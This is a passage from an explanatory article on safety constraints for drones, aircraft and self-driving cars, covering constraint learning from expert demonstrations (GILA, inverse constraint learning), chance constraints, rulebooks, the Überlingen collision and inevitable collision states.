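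Gatekeeper also stayed about as close to the planned formation as the optimisation method did. The barrier method slowed the vehicles much more. It made the leader deviate from its safe path, because that path approached the edge of a zone faster than the inequality allowed.

The result is weaker evidence against barrier functions than it appears in the table. Agrawal and Panagou acknowledge that the functions they used may not have been valid under these speed limits, in which case the usual guarantee doesn't apply. Gatekeeper also benefited from a safe path computed beforehand. Computing that path took 13 seconds, which can't be included in gatekeeper's 3.6 seconds.

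The simulation ignored collisions between the three vehicles, which is its most important limit for shared airspace. Both followers use the leader's path as their backup, so they could collide there when they retreat from a zone. Agrawal and Panagou left this problem to future work. They also omitted wind and other disturbances from this version, although an earlier one included them.

### What each method assumes

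Each method protects the vehicle only under certain conditions:

| Method | Vehicle | Sensing | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence monitor | It can turn or stop in the time available | Its position and the map of zones are correct | Not considered |
| DAIDALUS | It can turn, climb and change speed as configured | It detects the other aircraft, and errors stay within the chosen limits | They keep their course and speed |
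| ACAS X | The aircraft and pilot respond roughly as the probabilities predict | Sensor errors match the estimated probabilities | Their movements match the probability model |
| Gatekeeper, 2025 version | It moves exactly as the model predicts | The area marked as safe really is safe | They stay out of that area for as long as the vehicle needs it |
| Barrier functions | The required control is always available | It knows its state and its distance from the boundary | Any movement of the boundary is included in the model |

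The last column matters because hovering, for example, is a good backup for a drone in front of a wall but isn't safe if another drone is flying towards the same spot.

Adding layers helps most when they don't depend on the same information. Aircraft can broadcast positions from satellite navigation, but a collision avoidance system has to confirm a broadcast by contacting the other aircraft's transponder before relying on it. A small drone may use satellite navigation for its own position and depend on similar broadcasts from its neighbours. If the satellite signal is wrong, the drone's geofence and traffic monitors can fail at the same time.

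## Can safety constraints be learned from experts?

In all the methods described so far, someone writes down the limits in advance, such as the map of closed zones for a geofence or the distance for a separation rule. But some limits exist only in the judgement of the people who do the job. For example, an experienced military planner may keep aircraft lower than usual when the enemy has surface-to-air missiles, a limit that no aircraft manual contains.

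DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded an attempt to learn safety constraints from an expert's decisions. The resulting system, the Generalized Integrated Learning Architecture (GILA), plans the use of military airspace. In *Inferring and Applying Safety Constraints to Guide an Ensemble of Planners*, Rebguns, Green and colleagues (2008) describe its Safety Constraint Learner/Checker, which infers the constraints and tests new plans against them.

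### The airspace manager's job

A military airspace manager works from a list of every block of airspace in use during a 24-hour period. Each block has an outline on the map, a lowest and highest altitude, and a start and end time. When pilots request new blocks, the manager must resolve any conflicts by moving blocks sideways, changing their altitudes or rescheduling them, while disturbing the missions as little as possible. In GILA's tests, 20 to 30 new requests typically caused 10 to 15 conflicts. Experts told the researchers that the job takes many years to learn, partly because a problem can have several good solutions.

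DARPA gave GILA only one expert demonstration to learn from, a record of the steps that an expert took to resolve one set of conflicts. Rebguns, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Learning and Verification of Safety Parameters for Airspace Deconfliction*, explain how three planners use it:

- The symbolic planner learns rules for choosing a type of change. For example, experts often reschedule a missile flight because its target fixes its route.
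- The decision-theoretic planner assumes that the expert was minimising some cost. It estimates that cost from the demonstration and looks for the cheapest solution to each new conflict.
- The case-based planner stores the conflicts that the expert solved, then adapts those solutions to similar conflicts.

A fourth program, the executive, splits a new problem into conflicts and assembles the planners' solutions into one plan. The planners can use the learned constraints, but they work separately, so two solutions that are acceptable on their own can break a constraint when combined.

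Suppose a patrol needs airspace at least 10,000 feet deep and has 20,000 to 35,000 feet. One planner raises the bottom to 24,000 feet to clear a drone below. Another lowers the top to 31,000 feet to clear a tanker above. Either change alone leaves 11,000 feet, but together they leave only 7,000, so the checker has to test the assembled plan.

### Learning a limit from one demonstration

Engineers write constraint templates by hand, such as "this type of aircraft has a maximum altitude", and the learner fills in the numbers. It can't learn about a hazard if nobody wrote a template for it.

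Each number starts as a probability distribution over possible limits. The learner updates it with Bayes' rule whenever the expert sets a relevant value. For a possible limit *L* and an observed altitude *e*, the rule is

$$P(L \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(e)}$$

P(*L*) is the probability of the limit before the observation, and P(*e* | *L*) is the probability that the expert would choose this altitude if *L* were the limit. To calculate P(*e* | *L*), Rebguns and colleagues assume that the expert never breaks a constraint and is equally likely to choose any safe altitude.

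Suppose the limit for a patrol is 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 or 60,000 feet, and all four are equally likely at first. The expert places the patrol at 38,000 feet, which rules out a limit of 30,000. The observation also favours lower limits among the rest. If the limit is 40,000 feet, the expert has fewer altitudes to choose from, so each has a higher probability. These are the results if the expert never places the patrol above 38,000 feet:

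| Possible limit | At first | After 1 placement | After 3 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 ft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40,000 ft | 25% | 41% | 55% | 83% |
| 50,000 ft | 25% | 32% | 28% | 14% |
| 60,000 ft | 25% | 27% | 16% | 3% |

This lets the program learn a limit even though the demonstration contains no unsafe examples.

The method assumes the expert is always right, which makes it fragile. If the true limit is 40,000 feet and the expert once enters 45,000 by mistake, the update gives the true limit a probability of zero. Later demonstrations can't correct this because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a new number, which leaves zero unchanged.

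### How serious is a violation?

The checker gives each violation a score, so that the planners can deal with the worst ones first. It takes the amount by which the plan exceeds each possible limit and averages these amounts, weighted by probability. For a maximum altitude, the 2009 version of the formula is

$$\sum_{L} P(L)\cdot \max(0,\; v - L)$$

where *v* is the altitude in the plan. In the 2008 example, the expert had used maximum altitudes of 38,000, 37,000 and 35,000 feet for a fighter, and these have probabilities of 0.21, 0.60 and 0.19. A new plan sets the maximum at 41,000 feet. The score is

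$$0.21\cdot 3{,}000 + 0.60\cdot 4{,}000 + 0.19\cdot 6{,}000 = 4{,}170 \text{ feet}$$

The checker then converts the score to a scale from 0 to 1 so it can compare a violation in altitude with one in time or distance. The 2009 version adds one standard deviation to the most likely limit, subtracts the result from the highest altitude that any of the aircraft can reach, and divides the score by the difference. If the highest altitude were 60,000 feet, a score of 4,170 feet would become about 0.19.

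The probabilities in this example contradict the learning rule. If the expert used 38,000 feet and is never wrong, then neither 37,000 nor 35,000 feet can be the limit. Only limits of 38,000 feet or more should remain, and the score could be at most 3,000 feet.

The executive discards any partial solution whose score exceeds a threshold set by human experts. The developers call the learned constraints hard, but a threshold above zero allows small violations. In a 2012 search example, the threshold was 1.0, the top of the scale, and the executive discarded a solution that scored 1.05. Scores on that scale shouldn't exceed 1, so a threshold of 1.0 would allow every violation with a valid score.

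### A safe altitude that the expert never used

Suppose the patrol's true limit is 50,000 feet. The expert stayed at or below 38,000 feet in all eight placements because nothing in those problems required going higher. A planner then proposes 45,000 feet, which is safe. The learner assigns 83% probability to a limit of 40,000 feet, so the checker reports a violation of about 4,100 feet. After only the first placement, it would have reported a violation of about 2,000 feet for the same altitude. The extra demonstrations raised the probability the learner assigns to the wrong limit, although none of them tested a higher altitude.

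The cause is the assumption that the expert chooses at random among safe altitudes. Rebguns and colleagues acknowledge that real managers choose altitudes to suit the mission and the surrounding traffic. The learner therefore cannot distinguish a habit or a convenient choice from a safety limit. Rebguns and colleagues add that the learned limits may differ from the true ones but are usually on the cautious side.

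Rejecting a safe altitude out of caution leaves fewer ways to resolve a conflict. The score can also rank dangers in the wrong order. If the true limit is instead 40,000 feet, a plan at 41,000 is unsafe but scores only about 830 feet, a fifth of the score for the safe plan at 45,000. A threshold between the two scores would accept the unsafe plan and reject the safe one.

### Finding the steps to blame

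When a plan breaks a constraint, the planners need to know which steps to change. In the 2008 version, the checker finds out by experiment. It lists the steps that could have contributed, removes every possible combination of them from the plan, and recalculates the violation score each time. If the score is 0.27 with step 14 in the plan and 0.08 without it, step 14 accounts for a difference of 0.19. The checker then converts the differences into percentages that add up to 100:

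| Steps removed | Share of blame |
|---|---|
| 14 | 3% |
| 17 | 4% |
| 38 | 20% |
| 14 and 17 | 7% |
| 17 and 38 | 28% |
| 14 and 38 | 3% |
| 14, 17 and 38 | 35% |

Steps 17 and 38 have a total of 24% of the blame when the checker removes them separately, but 28% when it removes them together, so they make each other worse. Removing both steps 14 and 38 helps much less than removing step 38 alone, so step 14 must be preventing part of the violation when step 38 is absent. Testing only one step at a time would miss both effects.

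Three suspect steps require seven experiments, ten require 1,023, and twenty require more than a million. The checker reduces the number of experiments by considering only relevant steps. For a limit on fighters' altitude, for example, it considers only steps that mention a fighter. Each planner then receives the blame for the steps it contributed.

### What did the tests measure?

In a DARPA test of the complete system, GILA scored an average of 92% for the quality of its solutions, compared with 90.6% for twelve human novices who had the same background information. GILA took about 3 hours and the novices about 3.5. This comparison doesn't show how much the safety component contributed, so Rebguns and colleagues ran GILA with and without it and compared the results with an expert's solution:

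| | With the learner/checker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Airspaces that GILA and the expert both moved | 30 | 27 |
| Airspaces that only GILA moved | 18 | 20 |
| Airspaces that only the expert moved | 22 | 25 |
| Agreement with the expert | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| Agreement on the type of change as well | 0.293 | 0.265 |

The agreement score is the number of airspaces that both GILA and the expert moved, divided by the number that either of them moved. With the safety component, the score is 30 out of 70. The stricter measure in the last row also requires GILA to make the same type of change as the expert, such as a change of altitude.

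The improvement was three more matches among the expert's 52 moves, across five test cases. Rebguns and colleagues report only the totals and no significance test, so all three could have come from one case. Even if the score had risen in every case, chance would produce five changes in the same direction one time in 16. The cases also reused the same three scenarios, so they were not fully independent. The experiment suggests that the component may help GILA imitate an expert, but it is too small to establish this.

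Agreement with the expert's plan is a poor measure of safety. A problem can have several good solutions, so a plan that differs from the expert's may be just as safe. A plan that agrees with it may also be dangerous, because even the stricter measure ignores the new values, which the learner is meant to get right. If the expert changes a fighter's altitude to 25,000 feet and GILA changes it to 65,000, this counts as agreement. A direct test would count how often GILA's plans broke the true limits, with and without the component, and how often the checker rejected safe plans.

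In 2012, Zhang, Shrestha and colleagues reported a larger test of the complete system in *An Ensemble Architecture for Learning Complex Problem-Solving Techniques from Demonstration*. An expert graded the solutions without knowing whether GILA or a person had produced them. GILA averaged 95.4 points out of 100, and 33 novices averaged 90.5. But the grade combined six qualities, including simplicity and originality, so it was not very sensitive to danger. The expert explained that one unacceptable altitude could disrupt the whole day's operations, but would lower the average for a 14-conflict problem only from 4.83 to 4.81 out of 5.

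In another run, GILA resolved a conflict by moving an airspace across the front line into enemy territory, so its learned constraints evidently allowed this. After solving a practice problem, it changed an altitude instead.

The developers also taught the case-based planner incorrect methods to confirm that it was learning from the demonstration and not relying on built-in knowledge. It used those methods on new problems, which shows that the planner will also copy an expert's mistakes. Zhang, Shrestha and colleagues left the problem of experts who make mistakes or disagree to future work.

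### Learning from what experts avoid

GILA's learner uses only the values that an expert chose. Inverse constraint learning also takes into account what the expert could have gained by choosing differently. If an expert passes up a better route, a constraint may be the reason.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common form of inverse constraint learning, in which the reward is known in advance and only the constraint must be learned. A program repeatedly finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under its current estimate of the constraint, then updates the estimate to separate the states visited by this behaviour from those visited by the expert.

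In the delivery example, suppose the program doesn't know that C2 is closed. An expert flies from A2 through B2, B1, C1, D1 and D2 to E2, which takes six moves. The program's best route goes straight through B2, C2 and D2 and takes four. The expert also visited B2 and D2, so only C2 can explain the detour, and this one demonstration is enough to find the closed cell.

The same demonstration doesn't show whether the northern route through B3, C3 and D3 is open, because that route also takes six moves and the expert had no reason to prefer it. Similarly, avoiding 45,000 feet is evidence of an altitude limit only if flying there would have saved the expert trouble.

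A program can still mistake an unvisited state for a forbidden one. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) tested a method on a 36-cell grid with 20 demonstrations. Half came from a simulated expert that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells that neither expert had happened to visit.

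Their program searches for forbidden cells among those that no expert visited. It marks a cell as forbidden if doing so makes the observed routes sufficiently more likely. Forbidding almost any unvisited cell makes them somewhat more likely, because it removes routes that the experts could have taken but didn't. The program stops when the improvement falls below a threshold, so the threshold affects how many safe cells it forbids.

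More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes choosing new starting points and goals to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. For the patrol, this could mean giving the manager a problem that is easiest to solve at 45,000 feet. If the manager uses that altitude, it is safe, but if the manager chooses a more awkward solution, there is probably a limit.

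### Learning without unsafe examples

Some methods also learn from examples of behaviour that may be unsafe, but nobody should fly a drone into closed airspace to collect data. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate such examples in simulation. Their method, CF-KKT, has four steps:

1. **Learn how the vehicle moves.** The program uses the expert's demonstrations to learn how each control changes the vehicle's state.
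2. **Vary the demonstrations.** It takes short stretches of them, makes small random changes to the controls and simulates the results.
3. **Compare the rewards.** If a variation earns more than the expert's own controls, the program treats it as probably unsafe.
4. **Train a neural network.** The network learns to give high values to these variations and to treat the expert's states as safe. A further training term uses the conditions that a best solution under constraints must satisfy. For example, if the expert could gain by moving slightly closer to a wall but doesn't, a constraint should account for it.

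The third step compares more than the immediate reward. A short cut is no use if it leaves the vehicle in a bad position, so the program scores a stretch of *H* moves by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^{H}\,\hat V(x_H)$$

where *r* is the reward for taking action *u* in state *x*, and V̂ estimates the reward still to come after the last move. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less.

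Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that, under ideal conditions, any variation of the expert's demonstration with a higher score must break the constraint. If the variation were safe, the expert could have used it and scored higher, so the demonstration would not have been optimal. The proof requires a perfect expert, the true model of the vehicle and the true future reward, and the researchers don't expect these conditions to hold exactly. The method also trains on the average value along each variation, so it may rate safe states as less safe if they lie on the same path as an unsafe one.

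In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT located a forbidden region more accurately than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses possibly unsafe data. The score is the area both predicted and truly unsafe divided by the area that is either, so a perfect map scores 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. The researchers counted the 15% of positions that each method rated most suspicious as unsafe, so the scores measure how well the methods located the region but not whether they could judge its size.

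A planner then used each map to find routes. This is the share of time that the vehicle spent in the forbidden region:

| Maze | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Even with the true map, the vehicle sometimes cut a corner because its controller didn't follow the planned route exactly. CF-KKT's results also varied widely between runs in the first two mazes.

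In five more complex tasks with simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. In the best case, a four-legged robot broke the constraint in an average of 2.8 of 1,000 time steps instead of 87.5. CF-KKT also used less data. It learned the constraint from 50,000 expert moves, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 moves from other behaviour. But in three of the tasks, the safer robots earned less reward. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) treat this tension as part of the problem and seek a balance between excessive caution and rewarding but possibly unsafe steps.

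These are large improvements, but violations in 2.8 of every 1,000 steps are still too many for a rule meant to keep aircraft apart. All the tests were simulations, so they don't show how the method would handle a human expert's habits and mistakes.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu also tested a simpler case that resembles GILA's. They gave a program the form of the constraint and one expert demonstration, leaving it a single number to find. The program recovered a simulated quadcopter's limit of 64 exactly. For a four-legged robot that had to stay above a position of −3, it put the boundary at −2.05, which would forbid some safe positions. A version of ICSDICE put the boundary at −3.99, which would allow unsafe ones.

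Both the simple and the more complex method depend on knowing what the expert wanted. Suppose C2 is open, but strong winds there drain the drone's battery, and the expert goes around to save power. A program built to assume that the expert is only minimizing distance will conclude that C2 is closed. A program could also make the opposite mistake and treat a closed zone as merely undesirable, which would turn a hard constraint into a soft one.

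## What should a planner do when no plan satisfies every constraint?

Constraints can rule out every plan, whether an engineer writes them or a program learns them. In the delivery example, a hard rule against flying over the playground does this. Before take-off, the operator can cancel the flight or reconsider the rules, but if the drone is already in the air, the planner still has to choose an action.

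The lack of a valid plan has three common causes, which need different remedies. The planner may be too uncertain about the world to guarantee anything, its rules may conflict, or the vehicle may already be in a state where every option ends badly.

### Limiting the risk

Engineers often model a drone's position error with a normal distribution, or bell curve. This distribution sets no upper limit on the error, so no margin around a closed zone is wide enough to guarantee that wind won't push the drone inside. A planner that required a guarantee would have to reject every flight.

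A chance constraint asks for less. If a plan has *T* steps and *x*ₜ is the drone's position at step *t*, the constraint is

$$P\big(x_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } T\big) \le \Delta$$

where Δ is the total risk that the operator accepts. This probability is hard to calculate directly because it covers many related errors at once. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes the usual solution, which is to split the total into a separate limit δₜ for each step. The split is safe because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the separate limits add up to Δ, the whole plan respects Δ.

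Suppose a drone flies along the edge of a closed zone, the planner checks 20 steps, and the operator accepts a total risk of 1%. Dividing that risk equally allows 0.05% per step. The drone's position error towards the zone is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Such an error has a 0.05% chance of exceeding 3.29 standard deviations in that direction, so the planned path has to stay at least 3.29 × 2 = 6.6 metres from the boundary.

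The margin changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk per step | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, equal shares | 0.05% | 6.6 m |
| 40 steps, equal shares | 0.025% | 7.0 m |
| Only 4 of 20 steps are near the zone, and they get nearly all the risk | 0.24% | 5.6 m |
| Total risk of one in a million, 20 steps | 0.000005% | 10.7 m |
| 20 steps, but the shape of the error distribution is unknown | 0.05% | 89 m |

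In the second row, the flight is no more dangerous than before, but checking it more often widens the margin because the sum counts the same gust again at each step it affects. If the checks are less frequent, however, the drone could enter the zone between one check and the next. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) notes that such estimates depend on the number and location of the points.

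Equal shares also waste risk on steps where the drone is far from any boundary. In an example from the 2014 paper, a racing car must finish as fast as possible with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so the planner should allow most of the risk at the corner.

Ono and Williams developed a method that starts by dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps, then moves unused risk to the steps that need it. Their method needs an initial plan in which every step is within its limit. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) gives the unused risk to steps that exceed their limits, which helps the planner find this initial plan. *Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* (2020) doesn't divide the risk among steps. Its planner adds up the risk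 along each path as it searches, and extends a path only while the total stays below the limit.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. Its 6.6-metre margin depends on the far end of the bell curve, where engineers have the least data. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) therefore limits the worst-case probability of a collision. If a planner knows only the mean and standard deviation of the error, the worst possible distribution requires a margin of 89 metres for the same risk. Few streets are that wide, so this cautious assumption can again leave the planner with no plan.

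A 1% limit would also be far too high for routine flights, because a company that flies 1,000 deliveries a day could break the rule about ten times daily and still be within the limit.

### Limiting the average

A constrained Markov decision process limits an average instead of a probability. Each action has a reward *R* and a separate cost *C*, and the planner looks for the policy π that solves

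$$\max_\pi\ E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

*E* stands for the expected value and *d* is the limit on the expected total cost. Let the cost be the number of seconds that a drone spends in a closed zone, with a limit of one second per flight and γ set to 1. Two very different policies meet this limit:

| Policy | Flights that enter the zone | Time inside on those flights | Average per flight | Within a 1% chance constraint? |
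|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner every time | 100% | 1 second | 1 second | No |
| Fly close to the zone in gusty wind | 1% | 100 seconds | 1 second | Yes |

The chance constraint rules out the first policy but doesn't limit how long the drone stays in the zone under the second. A limit on the average suits harm that builds up gradually, such as noise over a neighbourhood, while a chance constraint suits a single event that must almost never happen, such as a collision. An engineer can also express a chance constraint as a limit on an average by counting the first violation as 1 and later ones as 0. The expected total then equals the probability of a violation, but the state has to record whether one has already happened.

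A policy can also meet a limit on an average while sometimes choosing a route that is expected to exceed it. Suppose a short route spends an average of four seconds in a restricted zone, a longer route avoids the zone, and the limit is an average of one second per flight. The best policy may be to choose at random, taking the short route on one flight in four. The average over all flights is then one second, but the expected time in the zone on each flight that takes the short route is still four seconds.

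### Weights and priorities

Better wind data won't help if the rules themselves conflict. Asimov's "Runaround", as summarised in The Conversation, describes such a conflict. On Mercury, two people send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. Toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy the robot, so it retreats. Once out of danger, it turns back to obey the order, and it ends up going round in circles.

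The laws as written create no dilemma, because obeying orders ranks above self-preservation. But in the story they behave more like weights. The order was casual, and the manufacturer had made Speedy's self-preservation stronger than usual.

A simple formula reproduces the result. Let *d* be the robot's distance from the selenium in metres, and suppose a planner minimises

$$w\,d + \frac{100}{d}$$

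The first term is the penalty for not carrying out the order, and the second is the penalty for danger. With *w* = 1, the total is lowest at 10 metres, where the robot is in some danger and has no selenium. Doubling *w* moves this minimum to 7.1 metres. No finite weight moves it all the way to the selenium, so the planner's best compromise neither fetches the selenium nor keeps the robot out of danger.

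Strict priority keeps a planner from getting stuck between conflicting rules. The planner compares two plans on the highest-ranked rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. Under strict priority, Speedy, the robot in Isaac Asimov's "Runaround", would walk straight into the gas, and its owners might lose an expensive robot over a casual order. In the story, the humans solve the problem with a higher law, by putting themselves in danger and telling Speedy that they will die without the selenium.

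Minimum-violation planning applies strict priority to cases in which every plan breaks something. For each partial route, the planner keeps a list of how much the route violates each rule, in order of rank. It then searches for the route with the best list. These are the delivery drone's main options when C2 is closed, the second drone hovers at C3 and the playground is under C1, counting one violation for each cell on the route that breaks a rule:

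| Plan | Separation | Closed zone | Playground | Undelivered parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through C2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| North through C3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South through C1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the ranks in this order, the drone stays where it is, but it would fly south if delivery ranked above the playground rule. The planner therefore needs a rank for the goal as well as for each constraint. Weld and Etzioni rank the goal below dont-disturb and above restore, but with a longer list of rules, there are many more positions where the goal could go.

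Strict priority can also be too rigid. If the top rule is to maximise distance from the nearest building, the planner will prefer a route that stays one centimetre farther away over one that is a kilometre shorter. Such a rule needs a threshold, such as 20 metres, beyond which all routes tie and the planner compares them on the lower rules.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed this approach for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. In their framework, no outcome is infeasible. Each rule gives every outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and higher for worse violations, so a car can choose the least bad option even when all its options are bad.

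The choice of score determines what the car does after it has broken a rule. A speed rule could give 0 to a car that always stays below 45 km/h and 1 to any other car. Once a car has gone over the limit to avoid an accident, this rule gives it no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit instead, or that time multiplied by the highest excess speed.

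A rulebook is a set of such rules with some or all of them ranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r*,

$$r(x) > r(y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{some higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, *x* may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

In one of their examples, a car has to get past an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths:

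| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second |
| c | No | Yes | No | Third |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

When every path breaks some rule, a planner can compare the paths using a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance. Suppose a car can stay blocked behind an obstacle (path a), squeeze past it without leaving the lane (path b), cross the lane line to give it enough clearance (path c), or do the same by a longer route (path d). If the rulebook ranks being blocked as the worst violation and path length as the least important, then b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d. If it doesn't rank the lane rule against the clearance rule, the manufacturer can decide between b and c. The car takes b if the lane rule ranks higher and c if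 the clearance rule does.

Censi and colleagues prove that three changes to a rulebook never reverse its existing strict preferences: ranking rules it left unranked, combining equally ranked rules into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let each company extend it. But if an accident reveals a missing safety rule, adding that rule at the top may reverse earlier preferences, so the company has to test the car's behaviour again.

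Engineers who rank a planner's rules still use weights to combine rules of equal rank. In one experiment, a car had to change lanes near a junction, and the engineers added a penalty for late lane changes to a penalty for sharp turns. The car's path depended on how they weighted the two penalties. Ranking the rules at least limits such choices to rules of the same rank.

The company's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They considered every group's rank open to debate except that of human safety, which comes first. They argued that the most important rankings should be set by national or global regulations after a public discussion, not by engineers.

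In 2021 Wei Xiao, Calin Belta and colleagues applied rulebooks to vehicle controllers by combining ranked rules with control barrier functions. When no control satisfies all the rules, their method relaxes them step by step according to priority.

### Two orders over Überlingen

A ranking inside one vehicle may not be enough when several must act together. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Times are in UTC:

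| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | The collision avoidance system TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich begins to tell the Tupolev crew to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev crew starts to descend. TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the climb instruction. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
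| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. |

The Tupolev crew's rules did not make clear what to do. One passage in their manuals described the controller's instructions, together with keeping a lookout, as the most important protection against collisions, while another prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction. Under international documents, pilots were to use their best judgement. BFU called the regulations "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" and listed them among the causes.

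Either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. TCAS had instructed one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, and the investigators concluded that the controller's instruction would also have worked if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. It therefore mattered more that both crews used the same ranking than which authority they ranked first.

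There was a good reason to give TCAS priority, however, because it coordinates the initial instructions to the two aircraft, while the controller did not know that TCAS had issued any. TCAS could also reverse an instruction under certain conditions, but these never arose as both aircraft descended.

In October 2002, the investigators recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's orders, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees with that ranking, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website. The investigators also recommended sending TCAS instructions automatically to controllers.

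Other factors contributed besides the conflicting rules. The controller gave his instruction at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. He was working alone at two workstations, and technicians had switched off the main telephone system and a visual conflict warning. His employer had tolerated this kind of night staffing for years.

### When it is already too late

In some situations, no ranking can prevent an accident. *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state as one from which the vehicle eventually collides whatever it does. If *x*ᵤ(*t*) is the vehicle's state at time *t* under the sequence of controls *u*, and *O*(*t*) is the set of states in which it hits something at that time, the set of inevitable collision states is

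$$\{x_0 : \text{for every } u \text{ there is a } t \ge 0 \text{ with } x_u(t) \in O(t)\}$$

A state in which a collision is inevitable is worse than a trap. A drone in a trap can't reach its goal legally, but it may be able to hover there safely. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall.

The region grows quickly with speed. In a street too narrow for turning, doubling a drone's speed quadruples its braking distance. If the drone has room to turn, the region is smaller but harder to calculate.

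*Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* (Althoff, Brand and colleagues, 2011) points out that a planner can't work out the region of inevitable collision states for each obstacle separately. Suppose a drone is too close to a wide sign to stop and can only pass it on the left, where a lamp post stands. The drone could avoid the lamp post by going right, but then it would hit the sign. It can avoid either obstacle alone, but not both.

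Moving obstacles make the problem harder because the planner needs their positions at all later times. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* explains that most approximations either are too cautious or give no real guarantee. Its method ensures safety forever in only two special cases. Some researchers accept a weaker standard, under which a collision may occur but the robot will already have stopped. A backup controller avoids much of the calculation because it needs only one safe way to escape.

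Once a collision is certain, the planner can still reduce the harm if its rules distinguish between bad outcomes. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Braking then improves the score even when the car can't stop in time.

In a planning test at nuTonomy, a car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead. One was coming towards it on the wrong side of the road and the other was in the opposite lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. If it braked immediately in its own lane, it would hit the first vehicle at about 4 metres per second, with less than a fifth of its original kinetic energy.

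The planner's choice depended on how it ranked collisions. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane because this gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. The second ranking protects the car's owner from blame but leads to a faster impact. This is a strong argument for letting the public, not the manufacturer, choose the ranking.

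### The freezing robot

Avoiding every possible collision can leave a robot unable to move. In a crowd, the set of inevitable collision states may be so large that the robot has to stop and wait too often, according to *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff, Althoff and colleagues). The paper replaces the set with an estimate of the collision probability in each state, so the robot can move whenever that probability is low enough.

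*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies this as the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that there is usually a way through.

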